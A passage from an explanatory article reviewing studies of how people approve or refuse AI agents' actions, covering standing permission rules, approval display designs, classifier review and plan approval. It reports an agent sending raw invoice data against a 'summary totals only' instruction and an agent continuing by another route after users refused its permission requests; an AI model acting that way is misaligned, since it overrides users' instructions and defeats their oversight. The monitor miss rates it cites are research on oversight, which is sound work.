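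The remaining 35 participants wrote standing rules before the day began. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action (spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something and reading private data). The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions. When prompted, they approved 67% of the extra actions. After statistical adjustment, this group blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than people who answered every prompt (95% interval 8 to 32 points). Once Yan included the time spent writing rules, the time saved was too small to be reliable.

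Yan compared whole designs, so he can't say why the rules backfired. Perhaps people who had just set up their own protections felt safe. Yan also recruited more participants for this group alone after the initial random assignment, which slightly weakens the comparison. The session took only a few minutes, too short to show whether fewer prompts help someone who uses an agent every day. Still, the result counts against the assumption that people automatically answer a more precise agent more carefully.

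*Options, Not Clicks* tested limited permissions, which let the agent repeat an action without asking again within a boundary the user has approved. Users chose these permissions 46.3% of the time with the new interface, 3.5 times as often as with the ordinary one. Limited permissions could be a safer replacement for some "Always Allow" clicks. The result shows that people will accept narrower permissions when the interface offers them, but it doesn't show that they notice more mistakes.

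### Better questions

Changing the question's content had a clearer effect. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each approved or denied 12 requests, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user had told an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only", but the agent copied the raw invoice data into a file and asked to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the file name were both fine, so only someone who knew how the agent had made the file could see the problem.

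Each volunteer used one of four displays:

| What the person saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

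According to the summary in the invoice case, the attachment came from raw invoice rows and the agent was about to send it to the auditor. The summary did not cover whether this broke the user's instruction.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. When the same facts were arranged better, unsafe approvals fell further, from 32.5% to 24.2%, but that drop could be due to chance (the 95% interval runs from 20 points fewer to 4 points more). People took twice as long per decision with the best display as with the short description, and they rated it as considerably more work. This is a reason for a browser agent to save detailed questions for the few actions where the detail matters.

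The volunteers were probably more alert than ordinary users, because half of what they saw was unsafe. In real use, someone might approve a hundred harmless purchases before a bad one. The summary can also leave out violations, since the monitor that supplies its facts caught only 89.2% of 120 violations in a separate test. Hossain and colleagues note another risk from an earlier study of agent logs by Grunde-McLaughlin's team, in which a display that helped people find errors faster also gave them false confidence.

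A good question is also of little use if the agent works around a refusal. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* had refused several permission requests, only to see the agent continue in another way, and wasn't sure whether it still respected the limit. Similarly, a user who refuses to let a browser agent sign up for a store account presumably doesn't want it to open one with a different store.

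### Automatic review and approval of a plan

Anthropic responded to its own figures by making automatic review the default for most of its individual and team plans. A classifier now determines whether Claude Code may run a command. This also lets users start a large task and walk away, which Anthropic had acknowledged in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that they couldn't do under the old default.

If Hyrax's figures are right, the classifier is far better than a tired person at spotting dangerous commands, though it still missed 11% of them. Shopping is different because an order for mascarpone isn't dangerous, but it is wrong if the user wanted ricotta. A classifier could check the order against the user's request, but not against a preference the user never mentioned. An automatic reviewer could therefore take over some security questions, but the user would still have to answer questions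 about what they want.

People may also pay more attention if the agent asks them to approve a whole plan. Hyrax reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual prompts. These figures don't come from an experiment, and many users probably rejected a plan because they preferred a different approach, not because they had spotted a danger. But the 39% rejection rate suggests that they read the plans.

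A plan might have helped Fowler. If Operator had first written "I will compare prices, choose the cheapest eggs and order them", he could have removed the last step before it visited any shop. If he had left that step in, Operator would still have had to ask him at checkout so that he could catch the $31.43 total.
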